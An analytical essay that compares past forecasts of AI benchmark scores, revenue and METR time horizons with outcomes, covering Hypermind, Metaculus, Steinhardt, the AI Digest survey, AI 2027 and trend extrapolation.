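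A price also reflects the chance that the judges will accept the evidence. A trader who is 90% sure that an AI system will reach some level, but only 70% sure that the result would count, should pay no more than 63 cents for a contract that pays $1. Forecasting platforms have the same difficulty. *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* (Lawrence, 2023) received forecasts from 64 Metaculus members, with a combined median of 26 May 2025. Metaculus annulled the question that September, so those forecasts don't count toward its record.

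### Hypermind's forecasts for 2022

The best-known test of a platform on AI benchmarks began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created MATH, commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to collect predictions of the best AI score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The contest was a scored poll rather than a market. Participants entered a probability distribution for each score and shared a prize pool according to their accuracy.

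Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first set of forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Signed error (points) | Signed error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.4 |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.2 |

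Two of the four results, those for MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, when only one in ten should. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. But the average error of 11.6 points comes mostly from MATH. Without MATH, the average error is 3.0 points, and one of the three remaining forecasts was too high.

Even the MATH error depended partly on timing. Google published the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The best score until then was about 7%, so if Steinhardt had set the deadline a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been a slight overestimate. But the forecasters' predictions for later years were also too low. They expected only 21% in June 2023 and 52% in June 2025, and scores passed 21% a year early and 52% about two years early.

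The forecasters may have missed this progress because they were careless or because it was hard to foresee. The prizes were small, with a $5,000 pool per benchmark for four years of questions, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution could be, so some ranges were narrower than the participants wanted. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have included the result without that limit, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

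Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score, using software with no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Better pay and a better interface evidently didn't keep the group from underestimating progress.

Choosing an expert instead wouldn't have helped in 2021. Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress Hypermind's participants expected on MATH, and he thought he expected more progress than the typical machine-learning researcher did. Someone comparing the sources on this first round would have preferred Hypermind to Steinhardt.

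### The 2023 round reversed the order

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt began publishing his own forecasts. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, July 2022) describes an hour-long exercise in which he and his research group listed possible improvements to existing models, estimated how much each might add, and allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress on MATH. He forecast a score of 71% on MATH, then raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%.

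The table compares the medians from that month with the scores on 30 June 2023, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt gave no exact Metaculus median for MMLU but said it was very close to his own.

| Source | MATH forecast | Signed error (points) | MMLU forecast | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 74% | −4.4 | about 82% | about +4 |
| Steinhardt | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 |
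| Hypermind | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked Metaculus about level with himself, followed by the domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast but far outside Hypermind's distribution.

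Hypermind's participants had less excuse for the MMLU forecast than the others. Their questions stayed open until 14 August, a month after Steinhardt published his forecasts. Their July median was 72.5%, but using the better of two existing models, Chinchilla and Minerva, on each subject would already have given 74.2%. Chinchilla was the leading model, but Minerva was much better on the science subjects that make up a third of MMLU.

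A commenter on Steinhardt's article who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament wrote that they had known GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the public did, and had not answered the question for that reason. Another commenter argued that forecasting contests should welcome inside information, and a third replied that people who have promised secrecy must not use it. Such people could make money in a prediction market, but they would have to break the same promise, so prices may miss some of what AI companies know.

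On MATH, Metaculus's forecast was too high and Hypermind's was too low. Their simple average was 69.05%, half a percentage point from the actual score and closer than Metaculus, Hypermind or Steinhardt alone. On MMLU, all three median forecasts were too low, and averaging them would have been less accurate than relying on Metaculus or Steinhardt.

### How much the ranking can bear

Two benchmarks are a very small sample, and on one of them a rule about training data determined whether the error was positive or negative. The paper behind the model that scored 69.6% on MATH also described a better way of choosing among the model's answers, which raised the score by about 10 points. Steinhardt excluded that version because its training had used data that the rules did not allow. If he had accepted it, Metaculus's error would have been roughly +6 points instead of −4.4, and the forecasts would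 not have bracketed the result. The exclusion may also explain why Metaculus members' final forecasts were worse than their early ones. The last median on the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. The excluded score would have been near the top of that range, and the accepted one was just below it.

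Steinhardt wrote the questions, competed, judged unclear cases on MATH and ranked the competitors. He acknowledged that making forecasts he would also resolve was "perhaps a bit sketchy". More importantly, he had adjusted his MATH forecast towards Metaculus's, so their near-tie is not independent evidence that both sources were good.

He also checked whether his forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. He attributed the rise on MATH, which he rounded to 18 points, mainly to a larger and better-trained model and to training it on its own step-by-step solutions. Most of the improvements he had listed happened and had roughly the effects he expected, although he forgot that newer models would also train on more data. His accuracy is therefore less likely to have been luck, but he was judging his own reasoning.

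The evidence for the positions of the tournament's two groups was weaker. They forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so Steinhardt had no outcome to compare with their forecasts. He instead used Metaculus's forecast for 2024, as it stood in August 2023. For each group, he found the score that it had given a 5% chance of being exceeded, then looked up the chance that Metaculus members gave of a higher score. If a group had agreed with Metaculus, that chance would also have been about 5%. It was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the experts.

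This procedure measures distance from Metaculus, so it would have penalised a group for correctly disagreeing with Metaculus. The tournament's questions have since resolved, and the experts still rank above the superforecasters because they gave both results a higher probability. The evidence for ranking Metaculus above the experts is weaker. In July 2022, the Metaculus median for MATH in 2024 was 83%, and the experts' median in the tournament's final stage was 80%, so choosing Metaculus over the experts would have changed the forecast on that benchmark by only three percentage points.

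Minerva's timing further complicates the comparison. The tournament's first forecasts were due around the time Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters' initial forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% by 2024, while the experts' were much higher. Some of the experts may have heard about Minerva before submitting their forecasts. By the final stage, around October, both groups had had months to take the result into account, so those forecasts are better evidence of judgement and depend less on who had read the latest paper.

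### What happened after 2023

The official questions for 2024 and 2025 have been slow to resolve. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) in June 2025 and had still not resolved it that November. In a separate question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the best score by the start of 2025, and it resolved at 94.8%.

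The rules may differ slightly from Steinhardt's, but the gap is large enough to be informative. In July 2022, the Metaculus median for June 2025 was 88%. The best score passed that level at least six months early, and the forecast was too low by about 7 points, or 0.9 logits. Hypermind's 2021 forecast of 52% for the same date was too low by 43 points, or 2.8 logits. Metaculus members forecast slightly too high one year ahead and too low over a longer period, so their good result in 2023 doesn't show that they had the pace of progress right.

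The final forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, almost exactly correct, but by then members could look up most of the answer. A record based on closing forecasts can make any platform look nearly perfect. A planner who has to act two years ahead needs to know how accurate the platform's forecasts were at that range.

Correcting Hypermind's 2023 forecasts by its 2022 errors would have made the MATH forecast worse and the MMLU forecast better. Adding the 37.6-point error from 2022 to the 2023 MATH forecast of 64.1% gives 101.7%, an impossible score. Making the correction in logits gives about 93%, which is still 23 points too high. The forecasters had already raised that forecast from 21% after seeing Minerva's result. On MMLU they had adjusted too little, so adding the 2022 error of 10.4 points would have cut the 2023 error from 13.9 points to 3.5.

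### Metaculus on a wider set of AI questions

A larger sample comes from a tournament about AI progress that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists a $50,000 prize pool and dates of December 2020 to May 2023. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind to collaborate on the tournament, but Open Philanthropy's (2023) published analysis covers only Metaculus.

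By June 2023, 69 of 111 questions had resolved clearly. For each, the analyst found the percentile of the Metaculus Prediction at which the outcome fell, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. Across all 69 questions, the percentiles were spread about as evenly as an unbiased source's would be, but within categories they were not. Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers researchers would publish. Its forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also a little high, but chance could explain the difference.

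Errors on the benchmark questions differed significantly from those in each other category (p < 0.01 in a regression), although a second check was less decisive for economic measures. There was "no bias overall" because errors in opposite directions cancelled, and with more benchmark questions the total would have shown an underestimate. The benchmark result is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what AI systems will be able to do. By contrast, some of the computing questions concerned a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field.

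Metaculus did worse on AI questions with numerical answers than on numerical questions overall, with an average log score of 0.70 compared with 2.17. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely scores zero. About 70% of the AI forecasts scored above zero. Many of the AI questions stopped taking forecasts a year or more before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so the lower average is probably partly due to harder questions.

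Questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and scores were no better at the upper end of that range. Open Philanthropy notes a similar claim by Manifold that adding traders beyond about 15 makes little difference to how well prices match outcomes.

A smaller, more select group may have done better. In late 2019 and early 2020, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists answered a separate set of questions, 34 of which had resolved. Their average log score on the 11 numerical ones was 1.77, and their errors showed no bias in either direction. But the questions were different, and there were too few to check benchmarks separately.

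On yes/no questions, Metaculus members seem to have overestimated AI progress instead. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis that found weak evidence of this. Members' probabilities implied that about 17 of 41 developments would happen by their deadlines, and 11 did. In some of the other cases, nobody had tried to beat the existing result, or a team had succeeded without publishing in the required form. Most of the questions lasted only a few months, so they partly tested whether someone would demonstrate and report an ability in time. Forecasters can overestimate the chance of that while underestimating the ability itself.

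The tournament's benchmark result and Steinhardt's favourable ranking are compatible. Most of the tournament's questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many of the forecasts predate the surprises of 2022. Steinhardt scored forecasts that members made or updated after Minerva. Metaculus may have become less biased by learning from Minerva's result, but the later MATH score suggests that it hadn't removed the bias over longer periods.

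### Whether Metaculus did no better than chance

In March 2023, an analysis of Metaculus's AI questions found that the median of members' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.237, which it described as close to the 0.25 expected from chance. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of its AI questions and that the score on all 64 was 0.207.

A forecaster's Brier score depends partly on how hard the questions are to predict. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%, so a score near 0.25 can come from ignorance or from accurate forecasts of uncertain events.

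Metaculus also pointed to the questions with numerical answers or dates, where the members' median scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 from spreading probability evenly over the range. Analysts repeatedly resampled the questions and found a less than 0.1% chance that luck would produce a lead that large.

Metaculus has the better of this argument, but the baselines it chose are easy to beat. A forecaster who knew only that 36% of such questions resolve yes could answer 36% every time and get a Brier score of 0.23, and 0.207 is only a modest improvement on that. The range for a numerical question usually includes values that nobody takes seriously, so a forecast spread evenly across it is also easy to beat. Neither side measured whether forecasts erred in one direction, and the tournament's forecasts were too low on benchmarks even though they beat chance overall.

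### Too few market prices to estimate a bias

The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which had a deadline of the end of 2025, was priced at 45% on 12 July 2025. Google's gold-standard result followed later that month. The market had a volume of about 5 million in play money, so thin trading is unlikely to explain the price.

The traders' price of 45% was far above the 2.3% and 8.6% that superforecasters and experts gave in 2022, but the traders had three more years of information, including news that AI systems had already reached silver-medal level. A single event at that price also doesn't show that the traders underestimated AI.

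The Manifold price can't be used to judge Polymarket or Kalshi, where people stake real money. A useful record for any of these sites would list the prices of many AI capability contracts, including those that resolved "no", at a fixed time before each deadline, such as six months. Suppose the prices averaged 30 cents and 45% of the events happened. It would take about 37 independent contracts for that 15-point gap to be twice its standard error, and so distinguishable from luck.

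Contracts that depend on the same few models have correlated errors, so adding more of them soon stops helping. If the correlation is only 0.1, a thousand contracts provide less information than ten independent ones. Even after an exchange resolves hundreds of AI contracts in a year, traders might be unable to tell a 15-point bias from the effect of one surprising release.

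## Checking the record of forecasters who expect fast progress

Superforecasters, domain experts and Metaculus members all forecast benchmark scores that were too low, at least over several years. People who expect AI to advance quickly might forecast scores that are too high, and weighting sources can only remove an underestimate if some sources overestimate. The largest set of their forecasts comes from AI Digest, a website about AI trends, which asked its readers at the end of 2024 to make predictions for 2025.

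### Who answered the AI Digest survey

According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data. AI Digest promoted it on Twitter and through a mailing list and personal contacts. Some well-known AI researchers shared their answers, so their followers may have responded too.

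These respondents chose to take part, and they were unusual. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

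### The benchmark forecasts

The survey asked respondents to predict the best score on each of five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. The last two columns show signed errors calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Result | Signed error (points) | Signed error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | – | – |
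| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

RE-Bench scores can't be converted to logits because they can exceed 1, the score for a strong solution by human experts. The 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, so the forecast may not be as excellent as it looks.

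The other four errors average +0.27 logits, with a standard error of about 0.34. Even if the group had no bias, chance would produce an average at least this far from zero about half the time. So these results don't show that the group underestimates progress.

They don't show that it is unbiased either. With only four errors, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.8 to +1.4 logits. A forecast of 50% could therefore need correcting to anything between 31% and 79%. Hypermind's errors in 2022, which looked bad, average about +0.6 logits, well inside the interval. Even this interval is too narrow if the four errors are correlated, as they probably are.

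Small decisions about the data also change the average. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which alone raised the average from +0.19 to +0.27. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July, so the eventual winner wasn't scored on quite the same test that the forecasters had considered.

The Cybench error is partly excusable. AI Digest told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same improvement in logits, they would have forecast about 71%, which would remove about two-fifths of the error. Some respondents also argued that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. This was plausible, but it made their forecasts worse.

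The group overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents noted that companies tune their models for this benchmark and that scores often rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and can't fully explain why scores stopped near 81%. Some respondents also started from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for its new model o3. AI Digest didn't accept that score because, it said, o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. The best score AI Digest accepted that December was 62%.

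### What changed when OpenAI announced o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, reporting that the model scored 24% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had exceeded 2%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people submitted forecasts before the announcement and 275 after it.

Respondents who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast of roughly 11% for FrontierMath, which was about 30 points too low (an error of about +1.7 logits). Those who answered afterwards gave a median of roughly 51%, which was about 10 points too high (about −0.4 logits). The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because it fell between the two. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, the same kind of people would have made one of the largest underestimates in any of these records.

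Expecting human-level machines by 2030 evidently didn't help the early respondents foresee an advance only weeks away. The later respondents may have overreacted partly because OpenAI had run the tests of o3 itself. On Epoch AI's tests, which decided the final result, o3 scored no more than about 18.7%.

### Ranges and revenue

More than a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. Across all five benchmarks, they contained it 81% of the time, very close to the intended 80%.

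That is encouraging, but it rests on only five outcomes, and the people who gave a range may have been more careful than the rest.

The forecasters did underestimate revenue. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' ranges included that figure.

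About half of this error may come from an outdated starting figure. AI Digest gave respondents revenue figures totaling $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the figure they saw, as many of their written explanations suggest, the median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4. It actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. The starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36 and the expected growth by a factor of 1.40, which together account for the error.

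People who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for it the following year. But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

### How AI 2027 compared with events

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made more ambitious predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems automate coding early in 2027 and far surpass human abilities by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the scenario's first numerical predictions with what happened.

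It expressed each comparison as a pace, where 1 means that progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, the group estimated that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. One of the clearest misses was SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the actual best was 74.5%, an error of −10.5 points or −0.7 logits, and it still hadn't reached 85% by December.

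The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the group averaged within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%. The lower figure is more useful for predicting what AI systems will be able to do. The group deserves some credit for preferring the calculation that made its scenario look worse.

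On time horizons, the group's scenario can look either accurate or much too fast, depending on the comparison curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding task that a system completes 80% of the time. This length grew 1.04 times as fast as the group's forecasting model typically projects in runs that match the scenario's timing. However, the graph the group originally published contained an error, and the length grew only 0.66 times as fast as its curve. A reader in April 2025 would have relied on that graph, so 0.66 is the fairer score for a track record.

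None of this measures the bias of the people involved very well, because a scenario describes one possible future and needn't be anyone's median forecast. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of 2030 for AI systems that outperform the best human coders, while the scenario reached that point in March 2027. His forecast could have been right even if events fell well behind the scenario.

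When the group graded itself again in August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%. Progress may well have sped up, since the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that AI coding was advancing faster than the group expected. But the August figure leaves out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, so we can't tell from the two gradings how much of the increase is real.

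Company leaders seem to have been too early by a similar or larger factor. Todd found that a reader would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. In the AI Futures Project's terms, that is 33% to 100% of the predicted pace. Many of these leaders also have products to sell and money to raise, which gives them a reason to sound optimistic whatever they believe.

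### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, has graded her own answers, which she submitted on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. Her forecasts had been too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too low for revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. Her high rank suggests that her benchmark forecasts still missed by less than other people's did.

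Within months, Cotra erred in the opposite direction, predicting too little progress. In January 2026, she forecast that by December the best AI system would complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on METR's tests. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. It may be impossible to say how wrong she was, because METR's tests included only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

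Her revenue forecast for 2026 already looks low again. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $110 billion in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July.

In January she also listed five tasks that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged in mid-August that AI systems had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would and had solved the hardest problem of that year's Mathematical Olympiad. They could probably make a simple story game and had arguably done the mathematics for a paper in a leading journal, but none had organised a wedding. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

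The list gives only modest support to that estimate. Cotra's probabilities implied that AI systems would manage five of the ten tasks by December, or about three by mid-August if successes came at a steady rate. They had managed three or four by then, depending on how one counts the mathematics. Cotra also judged her own forecasts, with help from two AI models that disagreed about some of them. She points out that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to suit AI systems.

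Lowering Cotra's 2026 forecasts to allow for her optimism in 2025 would have made her time-horizon forecast worse. Her revenue forecasts, by contrast, seem to have been too low both times.

### Whether to choose forecasters by their outlook

A sceptic can object that selecting people who expect fast progress means selecting a conclusion and calling it a forecast. Suppose one group always forecasts 10 points higher than another but knows nothing more. If a score comes in 12 points above the lower group's forecast one year, the higher group misses by only 2 points and looks expert. If the next score is only 1 point above the lower forecast, the higher group misses by 9. A reader who switched to the higher group after the first year has in effect added 10 points to the lower group's forecast, and it would be more honest to do that openly.

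The AI Digest survey allows a partial test because it recorded both respondents' outlook and their accuracy. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected such machines later. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a difference this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

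This is weak evidence against choosing forecasters by outlook alone. Almost everyone in the survey expected human-level machines by 2040, so it compared people who expect very fast progress with people who expect fast progress. It doesn't show how either group would compare with superforecasters. All the respondents also forecast the same five outcomes, and a year with different surprises could have favoured the other group.

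Outlook may also be a poor guide because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when human-level machines will arrive. This can happen if one of them thinks benchmark scores are weak evidence of the ability to do real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that such machines are decades away. A reader who picked Lifland for his earlier date might get much the same benchmark forecast from Erdil.

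The objection is weaker against the group as a whole. Respondents committed to their forecasts in advance, so the group wasn't selected for having been right about 2025. Their forecasts were also too high on only one of the five benchmarks, too low on two and nearly exact on the other two, whereas people who merely favoured high numbers would have overestimated most of them.

The results of some members of the AI Futures Project show that people who strongly expect fast progress can still forecast accurately. Of 413 ranked respondents, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well on Cybench, where most people guessed too low, and on public concern about AI, where most people guessed too high. A habit of guessing high can't explain both. But their three ranks are weaker evidence than three independent successes would be, because these are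 only the staff members who agreed to be named, colleagues tend to share opinions, and Lifland, who works with them, chose the scoring method and settled the results.

A second year of results would help to separate skill from luck. AI Digest ran a new survey that closed on 25 January 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published the median forecasts, and the year's results won't be final until 31 December. Manifold has markets on at least two of the same questions, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* and *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*. Their prices can't replace the missing medians, because traders can keep adjusting to models that the survey's respondents had never seen. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 leaderboards will be more useful. If the people who did best in 2025 do well again, a reader could choose them for their record, regardless of when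 they expect human-level machines.

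## Checking the record of trend extrapolation

Two analysts who extrapolate the same measurements with the same rule get the same forecast, whatever they expect of AI. A reader who extrapolates a trend therefore doesn't have to decide whose outlook to trust. But the analysts' choice of measurements and rule can change the forecast severalfold.

### Fitting a curve and continuing it

To extrapolate a trend, an analyst chooses a measure (such as the best score on a benchmark), the period to take data from, and a type of curve. The analyst then fits the curve to the data, extends it to the date of interest, and estimates how far off the result might be.

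For a score that can't go above 100%, the usual choice is an S-shaped curve,

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)),

where y is the score, x is the date, and the analyst picks a and b to fit the data. The curve is a straight line on the logit scale, since logit(y) = ax + b. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% last year and is 40% now. It has risen by 0.98 logits, and the same rise again gives 64% next year and 83% the year after. A straight line in percentage points would give 60% and 80%, then 100%, then an impossible 120%.

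A time horizon, measured in human working time, has no upper limit, so analysts usually assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and D is the doubling time. If the horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months, it will be two hours in seven months and four hours in 14 months.

An analyst can estimate the forecast's error with a backtest, which involves hiding the most recent data, fitting the curve to the rest and checking how well it predicts the hidden data. Bootstrapping instead refits the curve to many random resamples of the data and records how much the forecast changes. Both methods assume that the future will resemble the past about as closely as one part of the past resembled another.

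### Simple rules in the 2022 tournament

Economists have long judged human forecasters against extrapolations. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, argued that comparing forecasts with perfection is unrealistic because some quantities are harder to forecast than others. A simple extrapolation of the same quantity is subject to the same difficulty, so a forecaster who can't beat it adds nothing to it.

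The Forecasting Research Institute applied two such rules to the 38 resolved questions in its 2022 tournament. One rule predicted no change, and the other continued the current trend. Individual participants beat neither. There is weak evidence that the median of their forecasts beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

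This comparison covers every subject in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and the institute's summary gives no separate result for AI. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, because scores rose by more than the participants expected. Anyone who forecast even a small rise was therefore closer than the rule.

We can't assume that the trend rule did well on AI either. When Minerva appeared, the best score on MATH jumped from about 7% to 50.3% in a day. No reasonable curve through the earlier scores reaches 50.3% by that day, and a curve through both points rises by an absurd 2.6 logits overnight. An analyst would have needed a reason from outside the data to choose a rate between those two.

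### A forecast from March 2025

METR's time horizons provide a better test of extrapolation, because METR has measured many models on the same scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve to its chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. One of the measure's creators explains in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026) that a two-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour in the task, and warns that it doesn't mean a system can work alone for two hours.

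In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's later figures, the faster rate was one doubling every three to five months, but that estimate used only six data points.

A reader at the time could have extrapolated either rate. The table starts from the 60 minutes METR now gives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025. It counts seven months as 207 days.

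| Assumed doubling time | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 104 | 150 |
| Five months | 127 | 208 |
| Four months | 153 | 284 |
| Three months | 208 | 477 |
| METR's measurement | 214 | 320 |

The seven-month trend underestimated the horizons of both models by a factor of about two, or roughly one doubling. Each model arrived more than seven months before the trend would have reached that model's horizon. The original paper estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes, and starting from that estimate would have made both forecasts even lower.

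The faster rates did much better. The range from five months to three contains Claude Opus 4.5's result and falls just short of GPT-5's. So extrapolation in March 2025 could have given a large underestimate or a fairly good forecast, depending on whether the analyst trusted six years of data or six data points. Most careful analysts would have preferred the longer series.

Almost all of the seven-month trend's error had appeared by August. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 1.50, close to the 1.44 the trend implied. If a reader had corrected the trend in August for its GPT-5 error, the forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 would have been 308 minutes, only 4% too low. This correction is the same as restarting the curve from GPT-5, which most analysts would do anyway. Restarting the curve from each new measurement corrects its level, but the growth rate stays wrong unless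 the analyst also refits it.

### Why a later fit isn't a forecast

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, that rate gives 215 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly what METR measured. This match doesn't show that extrapolation predicted the result, because METR published the rate after GPT-5's release.

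But METR's data for the 89-day rate already included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so nobody could have used that rate in March 2025. Fitting picks the curve closest to the results overall, so a close match doesn't show that the curve can predict anything. METR's curve also gives 503 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is more than 50% too high, because a fit minimises the error over all the models and needn't pass near any particular one.

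A fair test of the 89-day rate can use only models released after METR calculated it, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out within days. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and applies the doubling times that METR found for three windows.

| Window | Doubling time (days) | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6, early February 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 6.9 hours | 22 hours |
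| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 7.9 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 9.4 hours | 122 hours |

METR measured about 12 hours, so all three forecasts were too low, and the one from the shortest window came closest. But METR's confidence interval for the model includes all three, and we can't tell from a single model two months later which window is right. The choice of window matters far more by the end of 2026, because the highest forecast in the last column is more than five times the lowest.

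### Choosing the window

Fitting a trend to a longer period averages out noise, and METR's measurements are noisy. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 was mostly in the range of one to four hours, where METR had just 14 tasks, so solving one more task raises a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that the confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the latter came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. A rate fitted to only one year of models could therefore easily be wrong.

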